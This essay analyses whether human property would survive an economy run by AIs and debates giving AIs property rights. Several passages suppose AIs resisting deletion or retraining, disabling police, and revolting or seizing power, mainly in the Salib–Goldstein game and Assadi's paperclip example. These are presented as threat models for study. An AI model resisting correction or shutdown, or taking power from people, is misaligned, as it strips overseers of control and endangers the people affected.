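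Those returns may be hard to get. Europe's landowners went into the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and a lot of political power. Much of the growth then came from factories, railways and mines, many of them started by newcomers, and farmland fell behind. Some old families did very well, such as the Duke of Westminster's, which is still enormously rich because its fields became some of the most expensive parts of London. But looking only at the aristocrats who are still famous for being rich would overstate how well aristocrats did as a group.

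Index funds save investors from having to guess which industry will win, but the usual ones only buy companies that are already listed. In a period of rapid change, a lot of the growth may happen earlier, in new private firms. Suppose new industries periodically replace the old ones, and the owners of the old industries get only half of the new ones each time. After seven rounds, the original owners hold less than 1% of the economy. If they get 99% each time instead, their share takes 69 rounds to fall by half. So humans need to capture nearly all of the growth to avoid losing their share quickly, and faster growth would bring the rounds closer together.

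American law already keeps many ordinary people out of private share sales. That rule would probably restrict AIs at least as much, so by itself it favours rich humans over poor ones more than it favours AIs over humans.

Issuing new shares could also dilute what humans own. If AI managers ran a company and paid themselves in new shares, increasing the total by 5% a year, everyone else's stake would halve in about 14 years. Shareholders can vote against this today, but they would find it harder to block if they couldn't judge whether the managers were worth the pay, or if the managers already held enough shares to win the vote.

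Humans might not have to live on investments alone. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the two replied that it depends partly on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making something, and brought up cost disease. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufactured goods got cheaper and took up less of total spending, while services such as nursing and teaching, where productivity rose slowly, took up more. So if only humans could do some work well, that work might earn a surprisingly large share of total income. But this would help humans as a group only if the customers included AIs. If only humans cared about having a human priest or a human football team, the wages would just move money between humans.

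Kulveit complains in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists writing about this period tend to change the numbers but not the structure of the economy. The example of 90 and 10 has the same weakness, since it assumes that shares will still exist and still entitle their owners to something.

### Taxes that never mention humans

Followers of Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist, want governments to tax the value of land but not buildings or wages. Many economists like the idea because nobody can respond to the tax by making less land. AIs might like it for the same reason, and the tax could be ruinous for humans.

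Suppose a family owns a house on a plot that an AI company would rent for 200,000 a year to put servers on. A tax of 90% of the land's rental value would be 180,000 a year. The AI company pays the same rate on its own plots out of what its servers earn, but the family's income is only 60,000, so it has to sell. The tax also lowers the sale price, because the buyer will owe it too. At a 5% return, the plot is worth 400,000 with the tax, compared with 4 million without it.

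This would probably pass Hamburger's tests for an ordinary tax, but it would still push humans off most of the land that AIs wanted. A rule that binds AI and human owners alike protects well against open seizure, but it doesn't help much when humans earn so much less from land than AIs would.

AIs could go further and tax matter. A 70-kilogram person contains about 13 kilograms of carbon, so a tax on carbon atoms would apply to people's own bodies. Governments have often taxed people simply for existing. England, for example, levied a poll tax before the Peasants' Revolt of 1381.

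The natural defence is to own assets that grow as fast as the tax. Suppose humans own 90 and owe a land tax of 1 a year, which rises 10% annually. After 30 years they owe 17.4 a year. If their wealth has grown 3% a year to 218 and yields 5%, they receive 10.9, which doesn't cover the tax. If it has grown 10% a year to about 1,570, they receive 79, which easily covers it. So the defence only works for the people who need it least, those whose wealth has kept up with the AI economy.

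AIs as a group might gain from such a tax, which would make it impossible to live off savings, but individual AIs might still oppose it because of the next-in-line argument. Americans leave the Amish alone, though somebody could surely make more money from their farms. Strong property rules make sense for owners who don't know how powerful they will be in the future, and who either dislike risk or gain a lot from trade and investment.

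How much this protects humans depends on how different the AIs are from each other. Specialised AIs with uncertain prospects would have good reason to want savings to be safe. AIs that could all do each other's jobs would gain much less from trading, and might care less about which of them did best.

### Votes

If AIs could vote, they could do all this openly. With 8 trillion AIs and 8 billion humans, humans would cast about one vote in a thousand. AIs could legally win every office in the United States, amend the Constitution and impose a 100% wealth tax on humans. The obvious precaution is to let AIs own property but not vote, as the law does with companies, though companies still influence the law.

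Humans might lose control of the state even if only humans voted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. They compare AI-funded states to countries funded by oil, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government dares to do, but AI soldiers might not refuse. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

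Redistribution could make this worse. If people lose their wages and depend on the state instead, the state gains power over them that it didn't have before. This is a problem for any arrangement in which humans live on transfers or a public fund.

Kulveit made a related reply to an essay by Patel and the economist Philip Trammell about inequality in a world where robots do all the work. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the human share of capital and the human ability to use force both go to zero. Threats then stop working, and humans next lose control of the state. The same objection applies to Patel's comparison between future humans and American retirees. Retirees collect their pensions from a state they help control, and it is hard to think of a group that kept its political power for good after losing all its economic importance.

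A group that loses economic power can still keep some political power for a while. Cheap American grain reduced British landowners' rents from the 1870s, but the House of Lords could still veto most laws until 1911, and most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. A few decades of political power might be very useful to humans if they used the time to make later arrangements hard to undo. But they might not have that long, since AIs could change the economy much faster than grain imports did.

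### Fraud, persuasion and wills

People could also hand over their property. An investor who buys worthless shares from a lying AI hasn't really consented, so this would be ordinary fraud by a far more capable swindler. If fraud took 1% of human wealth every year, humans in the earlier example would have about 162 after 30 years instead of 218.

Persuasion is harder to deal with because it can be legal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to take over some of the roles of friends, therapists and lovers, and they worry about AI-made content that exploits human weaknesses far more effectively than social media does. A widower who leaves his house to an AI companion may understand what he is doing. Some people already leave money for their pets. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, though a judge later cut it to $2 million.

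Unlike a dog that inherits money, an AI might never die. Each generation, people could leave a little of their wealth to AIs, which would never leave it back to anyone. Mowshowitz points out that people may have stopped dying of old age by then, which would slow this down a lot. The law could also help. California courts often presume undue influence when a dependent adult leaves money to a paid carer, and they could treat AI companions the same way. That assumes humans still had a say in the law and wanted this protection from companions they loved.

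### The quarrel over the permanent underclass

In 2026 many people in and around the AI industry were talking about a "permanent underclass". The idea is that once AI does all the work, anyone without capital will be stuck at the bottom for good, so it makes sense to get rich now. Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that getting rich won't save anybody, because the owners will end up in the underclass too.

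Borretti pictures a pyramid with AIs and robots doing the work at the base, the state enforcing property rights at the top, and a very thin layer of human shareholders in between. The shareholders don't work, fight or govern, so neither the AIs nor the state needs them. When a war comes, the state wants their factories and takes them, even though the shareholders sue. Borretti implies that an owner like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has no troops to stop it. At an arms company like Raytheon, the AI chief executive keeps making missiles under a new board of generals and members of Congress.

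The usual reply is that countries with secure property do better. Borretti agrees, but says this is because people work less when they expect the state to rob them, whereas obedient AIs would keep working, like bees after a beekeeper has taken their honey. In Borretti's account, human officials later lose power too. They are slow and need sleep, so states that leave decisions to AIs defeat states that don't in war.

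Unlike the AIs Assadi has in mind, the AIs in this story own nothing, so they don't fear losing property in a later seizure. Humans also order the first seizure. An economy full of perfectly obedient AIs would therefore remove one of the main protections for human owners, which is odd because most people hope AI will be obedient.

The war example is less convincing. States at war often leave much property in private hands. Britain taxed excess profits at 100% from 1940 and told factories what to make, but most factories still belonged to their shareholders when the war ended. Those owners and managers were useful, unlike the ones in Borretti's scenario. Still, a state that can already collect all the profit and direct all the production gains very little by taking the shares too. Borretti's argument may be a better case for very heavy taxes than for total expropriation. Borretti also admits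 that an economy in which humans kept some productive niches might work better than one run by AIs alone.

*Against the Permanent Underclass* makes a similar case from Roman history. Rich senators spent centuries reducing free farmers to dependence, but they didn't last as a class, because power moved to the soldiers they relied on. The essay adds that wealth can make its owner a target when power changes hands. When Sulla took over Rome, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, and the state seized their estates. Plutarch writes that Quintus Aurelius, who took no part in politics, found his name on the list and blamed his estate at Alba. AIs or officials who had just taken power and felt insecure might go after large human fortunes and ignore small ones.

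Kulveit is also pessimistic. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the belief that your labour will always be valuable the first level of "cope", and the same belief about your shares in AI companies the second. Mowshowitz broadly agrees, and thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to last indefinitely.

Séb Krier, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, warned in response to the earlier debate over Trammell and Patel's essay that predictions like these pile up assumptions, any of which could change the result. Borretti's forecast assumes that AIs do all the work, owners have no power of their own, a war comes, and the state seizes shares when it could simply tax them. If each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole forecast would have about a 41% chance. Mowshowitz notes that the comfortable forecast, in which humans keep their wealth, requires humanity to survive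 and thrive, humans to keep most of the capital, people to invest sensibly in a world they don't understand, and everyone to respect property without limit. With the same 80% chances, this forecast would also have about a 41% chance.

### Share, level and survival

Even if humans' wealth grows, rising land prices can reduce how much land it buys. In the dilution example, human wealth went from 90 to 218 in 30 years. If the price of land rose 10% a year over that period, it would end up 17.4 times as high, and the 218 would buy only about as much land as 12.5 did at the start. A rise of that size is plausible when AI wealth has grown 237-fold and AIs are also bidding for land.

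Kulveit and colleagues use the term absolute disempowerment for a world in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop making things that only humans want, or let the supply chains behind them decay. But entertainment and many medicines could be almost free. Whether people have more or less than before may therefore depend on which goods are counted, since a person could have unlimited films but not enough to eat.

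The threats differ in which of these they affect:

| Threat | Human share | Human level | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated takings | Falls | Falls if they come faster than growth | In danger if they reach homes and food |
| AIs earning and saving more | Falls a lot | Can still rise | Not in danger directly |
| New shares for AI managers | Falls | Falls unless the company grows faster | Not in danger directly |
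| Taxes on land or matter | Falls | Falls for anyone whose income lags behind | In danger |
| AI control of the law | Depends on the laws | Depends on the laws | In danger, since other protections rest on the law |
| Dearer land and energy | Falls for people who own neither | Falls for people who own neither | In danger |
| Fraud and persuasion | Falls slowly | Falls, very unevenly | In danger for some individuals |

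Rising prices are more dangerous than dilution, which gets much of the attention. Dilution reduces humans' share of wealth the most, but a smaller share doesn't by itself stop anyone from buying food. Suppose a household's income grows 3% a year, while the cost of the food, heating and rent it needs grows 10%. If these take 40% of its income at the start, they take all of it after about 14 years. If they start at 20%, this takes about 24 years, and if they start at 5%, about 46. Being rich delays the problem, but not for as long as one might expect.

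There are good reasons to think prices wouldn't rise like this for decades. AIs can build more power stations, and better farming could grow the same food on less land. Servers can sit in deserts or in space, where nobody wants to live. But these changes only hold prices down if supply grows as fast as what the AIs are willing to pay.

What humans own at the start could matter as much as how much they own. Suppose half of the original 90 is land, which they keep, and the other half grows at 3% a year. After 30 years they have the 45 of land, and the rest would buy about 6 more at the original prices. Their total is then 51, compared with 12.5 for humans who started with no land. The rise in prices would hardly affect a family with its own house, some farmland and a few solar panels, unless the land tax rose with prices.

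## Would letting AIs own property protect what humans own?

Several of the protections discussed so far depend on AIs having something to lose if property stops being safe. AIs currently own nothing, so some writers want to change the law to let them own property. These writers expect that AIs with savings of their own would be less likely to rob anyone. They mainly want to protect humans, though some also think AIs may deserve to own property.

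### Choosing a country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. At a workshop around the same time, most of the two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

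Hanson thinks humans should choose robots much as they would choose a foreign country to retire in. Someone who had to retire abroad would look for people they liked, low prices and little crime, and probably wouldn't check how the locals answered a survey about their values. Once humans have few skills to sell, they mostly need robots that respect their property, and because that world would be so rich, even a modest income should buy "a comfortable if not central place". His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others very unlike themselves.

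Hanson's conclusion depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. A British pensioner's property in Spain is fairly safe partly because Spaniards rely on the same courts and land registry. If Spain kept a separate registry for foreigners, it could cancel that one without alarming its own citizens. So humans would probably be safer if they and the AIs held the same kinds of shares, in the same registers. But Spain could still charge foreigners a higher tax, and humans would have no equivalent of the pensioner's home government or option to move to Portugal.

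A commenter on the essay asked why, if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we wouldn't give them other good values too. We probably should try, but an AI that benefits from a law has a reason to keep it even if its training goes somewhat wrong.

### Why both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, models the argument mathematically. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want the replacement. The AI can't pursue its goals if the company deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable the police, because they would take the company's side.

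Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who each choose once, with these invented payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. For AIs, it includes anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

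Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

The game leaves out partial expropriation, because the winner takes everything that survives the fight. It also treats all AIs as one player, so it leaves out any concern an AI might have about what other AIs will do to it.

### A right not to be deleted

Humans could try giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while still making them work. In one version of the game, AIs that obey then get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, so the AIs do better by obeying than by fighting. This works only if the AIs get more than 1,000, since otherwise they would rather fight, and humans get more than 3,000, since otherwise they would rather leave the AIs alone. The two payoffs must therefore add up to more than 4,000, which is possible if a successful attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999.

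Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would trust such a right, because treating AIs better makes humans poorer, so humans might withdraw the right as soon as they could.

When AIs let human rentiers keep a dividend, the AIs are poorer by the amount of the dividend. If AIs shouldn't trust humans to keep giving something away, rentiers shouldn't trust AIs to keep letting them have the dividend. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for an arrangement that makes both sides richer.

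### Trading 1,667 times

Enforceable contracts can make it rational to trade honestly. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and the price is 3. If both are honest, each ends up with 3. If no court will enforce the deal, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so rational people don't trade, and each is left with 1. If a court makes the cheat pay, cheating brings in only 2, so both sides prefer to be honest.

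A successful attack gains 5,000, but an attack can happen only once. Trade gains each side 3 per round and can continue. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein ignore that people, and perhaps AIs, care less about later gains. They say that including this would generally just mean more rounds, but that isn't always right. If each round is worth δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but one that traded once a month could discount it by only about 0.7% a year. In reality there might be billions of trades, so the condition could be easy to meet, but a year's trade with humans would have to be worth a lot compared with what the AIs could seize.

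If humans and AIs signed a contract not to attack each other and one side broke it, there might be no courts left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein have much more mundane contracts in mind, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. The AI would also have to own what it earned and be able to sue people who damaged or robbed it.

They illustrate this with the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants couldn't collect what the arrested merchants owed them, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Similarly, an AI that had lent money to humans would lose money if they were expropriated, even if nobody threatened its own property. Humans might therefore be safer owing money to AIs than owing nothing, at least if whoever took their property wouldn't repay the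 debts.

Even with all this trade, war remains possible. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trading. Suppose endless trade would be worth 10,000 to each side. An AI should then attack only if it thinks humans are more than 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth 5,100, a 10% chance is enough. So trade has to be worth much more than robbery to keep the peace when the sides are even slightly suspicious of each other. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs rights early would reduce the suspicion, because humans would be giving up some of what they could otherwise extract from weak AIs.

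There is some encouraging evidence that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is particularly relevant to AI ownership because a financial stake changed some votes even though participants didn't have to work with anyone. But AIs wouldn't necessarily react to owning shares as people do.

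### What would humans have to sell?

The argument works only if the trade continues. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs and humans could gain for a while just by swapping resources, but these gains end once each resource belongs to whoever values it most. After that, trade can continue only if humans have work to sell.

They imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay humans to look after its servers, because controlling robots would use chips that could be finding primes. Humans don't need those chips to live. But if the AI is short of energy, keeping humans alive uses up what it needs most, so it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Humans can therefore be worth paying even if they are no better than AIs at anything, but only if they live on things that AIs aren't short of.

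Property rights for AIs also matter only when the AIs are moderately powerful. Humans can control weak AIs without granting them rights, and AIs that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing would have no reason to respect property rights. Dominant AIs may be close to that powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to win with so little loss, since losing humans could destroy what it wanted. But their model seems more useful for the years before AIs become dominant, when everyone is still forming habits about whose property to respect.

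They would use those years to keep the two sides balanced. Courts could fine an AI that had money, and the law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AIs broad privacy rights and the right to copy themselves freely. They take no firm view on whether AIs should vote, and point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts even though they can't vote.

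### AIs with something to lose

Assadi's proposal relies on the next-in-line argument, so it doesn't depend on humans having jobs. It would give some AIs the right to refuse work, earn wages, and own shares, bonds and land. He told Filan that these rights should go to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across different situations, which ruled out Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model at the time. Humans could own the companies that make AIs, and anything else except the AIs themselves.

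Even an AI that only wants paperclips could get a job and buy some. Suppose honest work would bring it 100 paperclips, while a revolt has a 5% chance of bringing it 1,000 and otherwise brings nothing. The revolt would bring 50 on average, so the AI goes to work. If it can't keep any wages, the revolt looks better. But if a successful revolt would bring a million paperclips, the average is 50,000, and a salary of 100 won't prevent it. Assadi's argument therefore requires many AIs, none of which could carry out a revolution alone.

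In 2026, Patel made the related argument that if humans can't compete with AIs, their whole stake in the future depends on today's laws and contracts surviving, so AIs need to do well under those laws. He noted that humans still have the computers, the capital and most of the physical labour. AIs could in theory build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow faster by leasing human factories. He therefore expected AIs that stayed inside the system to outcompete the ones that left.

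He compared the alternative, training every future AI to love humanity, to Peru trying to make Xi Jinping and all his successors fall in love with it. He argued that Peru would do better to negotiate a deal with rewards and penalties. That makes sense for Peru, which has copper that China wants to buy, and for humans now, while they own nearly everything AIs need. The argument is less convincing once AIs have their own factories, unless by then they have become attached to the system for other reasons.

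Patel also worried that countries that made AI too hard to use would drive the growth to places with few taxes or controls. That could well happen, but it doesn't follow that AIs must own property, since a country can let companies use AIs without letting the AIs keep the money.

### Who would build an AI that keeps its wages?

Filan once asked Salib whether giving AIs rights was secretly a proposal to pause AI, and Assadi later took up the question. Training a leading model is very expensive, so a company might not train one if the model could keep everything it earned.

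Assadi's main answer is that companies would train AIs to hand over enough of their wages willingly. If no company could do that, none would build the AIs, so the proposal would cause a pause only if alignment turned out to be hard. He thinks this would give companies a commercial incentive to align AIs that they lack today. An AI uprising would endanger everyone, but the company that risked causing one would bear only a little of the harm. Assadi compares this to slavery in Virginia, where legislators debated abolition after Nat Turner's revolt. One person likened keeping slaves to running a tiger farm, which might make money for the owner but endangered the neighbours.

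Filan asked whether AIs might be worth building simply because they would be good trading partners. An AI that sold cancer treatments, for example, would benefit everyone. But the company that trained it would pay the full cost of training while everyone shared the benefits, so Filan and Assadi both doubted that gains from trade would be enough reason for a company to build one. They also considered treating the cost of training as a signing bonus. Assadi thought training made up roughly half the lifetime cost of a model, and had never heard of a signing bonus worth half of someone's total pay.

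The company could instead keep a fixed share of the AI's income. Suppose it spends $1 billion on training, and the AI earns $300 million a year after running costs. A 10% share would take 33 years to repay the money, far longer than companies now keep models in use. A 50% share would take less than seven. But a larger share for the company leaves the AI with less to lose from a revolt.

Filan's sharper objection was that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could presumably train it to do anything else, including leave humans alone. Assadi agreed that if such training were guaranteed to work forever, his proposal would have little point. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but he also expects values to drift as AIs make and select later AIs, and he wants property rights in place before that happens.

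This answer is reasonable, but it means the two parts of the proposal protect humans at different times. An AI that gives away all its wages has no savings to lose, so only its training protects people. Property starts to restrain AIs when they begin keeping their money, which is also when their values have begun to drift. In between, there could be a period when AIs no longer want to give humans anything but haven't saved enough to care about the property system. Letting AIs keep a small part of their wages from the start would probably help.

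### A smaller share in return for a better chance

The most obvious drawback of letting AIs own property is that they might soon own nearly everything, by earning and saving more than humans. Assadi thinks this will happen whatever humans do, in which case humans give up very little by agreeing to it now. But under present law, everything AIs produce belongs to people and companies, so it seems fairer to count their lost share as a real drawback.

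In return, Assadi expects the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement to be 5 to 10%, instead of perhaps twice that. These are guesses, and he changed his mind about the first one while giving it, but they help show what humans would be trading.

Suppose total wealth will reach 10,000. If AIs can own property, humans end up with 500 of it and have a 7.5% chance of losing everything. If AIs can't, humans keep all 10,000 but have a 15% chance of losing everything. On average, humans would have about 460 if AIs can own property and 8,500 if they can't. Letting AIs own property could still be better for humans, because wealth isn't worth much to people who are dead or enslaved, and the second 500 probably improves someone's life less than the first. If we count total loss as zero, humans should let AIs own property as long as having 10,000 would be less than about 9% better than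 having 500 (0.925/0.85 ≈ 1.09).

Someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life might think 500 was nearly as good as 10,000, while someone who wants humanity to settle other galaxies probably wouldn't. How much each person would give up also depends on who would own the 10,000. Most people own little or nothing of the companies that build AI, so a typical person would give up much less than the average suggests.

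Assadi's figures also leave out smaller losses, such as the loss of 10% of human property in a war. He thinks AI property rights would make these less likely too, and if he's right, the proposal is worth more than his calculation implies. But AI owners who were too nervous to support open seizure might still vote, if they could, for a tax that fell mostly on humans.

Most of the risk that Assadi thinks would remain seems to come from a single AI, or a closely coordinated group, suddenly leaving everyone else behind. If that is more likely than he supposed, the proposal does less to reduce the total risk. Suppose this scenario accounts for all of the remaining 7.5%, and we raise its probability to 30%. The total risk is then 30% with property rights for AIs and about 36% without them, so they remove about a sixth of the risk instead of half. The 9% threshold stays the same, because the proposal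 still improves the chance of survival by the same proportion.

### Could humans change their minds?

If humans gave AIs property before knowing whether AIs were trustworthy, they might not be able to take it back, because the AIs would have employees, tenants and lawyers, and many people would depend on them. Salib and Goldstein call this the best argument they can think of against acting early. They reply that only something very frightening, such as a failed takeover attempt by AIs, would make humans want to withdraw AIs' property rights, and that people would then unite to do it.

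This reply creates a problem for the rest of their argument. If humans could easily cancel the rights, AIs would have less reason to rely on them and more reason to prepare for a fight, but if humans couldn't, granting the rights by mistake would be permanent. Corporations face a milder version of this risk. Legislatures can change company law, but companies rarely have to fear that a government will abolish them all at once.

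Withdrawing the rights would also mean confiscating what the AIs had saved. Humans would themselves be carrying out a mass expropriation, and any AIs they hoped to go on living with would see it. Withdrawal would be easier while AIs owned very little, but if their wealth grew 20% a year, they would have a hundred times as much after about 25 years.

A trial with an end date wouldn't solve this, because an AI that expected to lose its savings when the trial ended would have a good reason to act before then. A limit on how much each AI could own might work better. The rules would stay the same from year to year, though humans could raise the limit as they learned more. But AIs could get around the limit by copying themselves, unless the law applied a single limit to an AI and all its copies.

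### The law in 2026

AIs can't currently own property, because the law treats them like other software. Companies can own property without being human, so legislators could in principle create a similar status for AIs. However, several American states have been moving to rule this out.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri also had bills pending in June. Tennessee's status is less clear, because JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that the legislature had passed a bill, but The Regulatory Review still counted it as pending in June. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James,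 2026) reported in September that a Kentucky legislator was introducing a similar bill, which would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

Ohio's bill is the most directly relevant because it would deny AIs legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition*. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Cody Maynard, as saying AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". That may be right for the AIs of 2026, but the comparison leaves out the worry that AIs, unlike hammers, could take people's property.

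The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for closing the question permanently. This slightly overstates their effect, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. But the laws would still make it harder to offer AIs property early, when Salib and Goldstein think the offer would do the most good.

One of the stronger arguments against AI personhood is that it could make it harder to hold people responsible for what AIs do. For instance, a company might blame an AI for a fraud, and the AI might have no money to compensate the victims. Legislators could deal with some of this by requiring AIs to carry insurance and keeping developers liable, but developers would surely lobby for weaker rules.

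Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that AI personhood would be unjustified and disastrous. They think current AIs are unlikely to be conscious, and that even conscious ones would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because leading systems work in swarms. The point about consciousness doesn't affect Salib and Goldstein, whose argument depends only on how AIs behave. Swarms are a more practical difficulty, because if a thousand copies of an AI earn a wage together and then half shut down, it isn't obvious who owns the money.

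Some AIs might end up with money anyway. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting payments after everyone has lost track of its owner. Because nobody would pay tax on its income, it could undercut competitors that did. Fagan proposes treating such an AI as abandoned property. Whoever gained control of it first could keep it, and the government or charities could offer bounties if that wasn't enough of an incentive. This may work well for AIs like the newsletter, but in Salib and Goldstein's game, capturing an independent AI counts as an attack, and a capable AI that knew about the bounty would have good reason to hide or to strike first.
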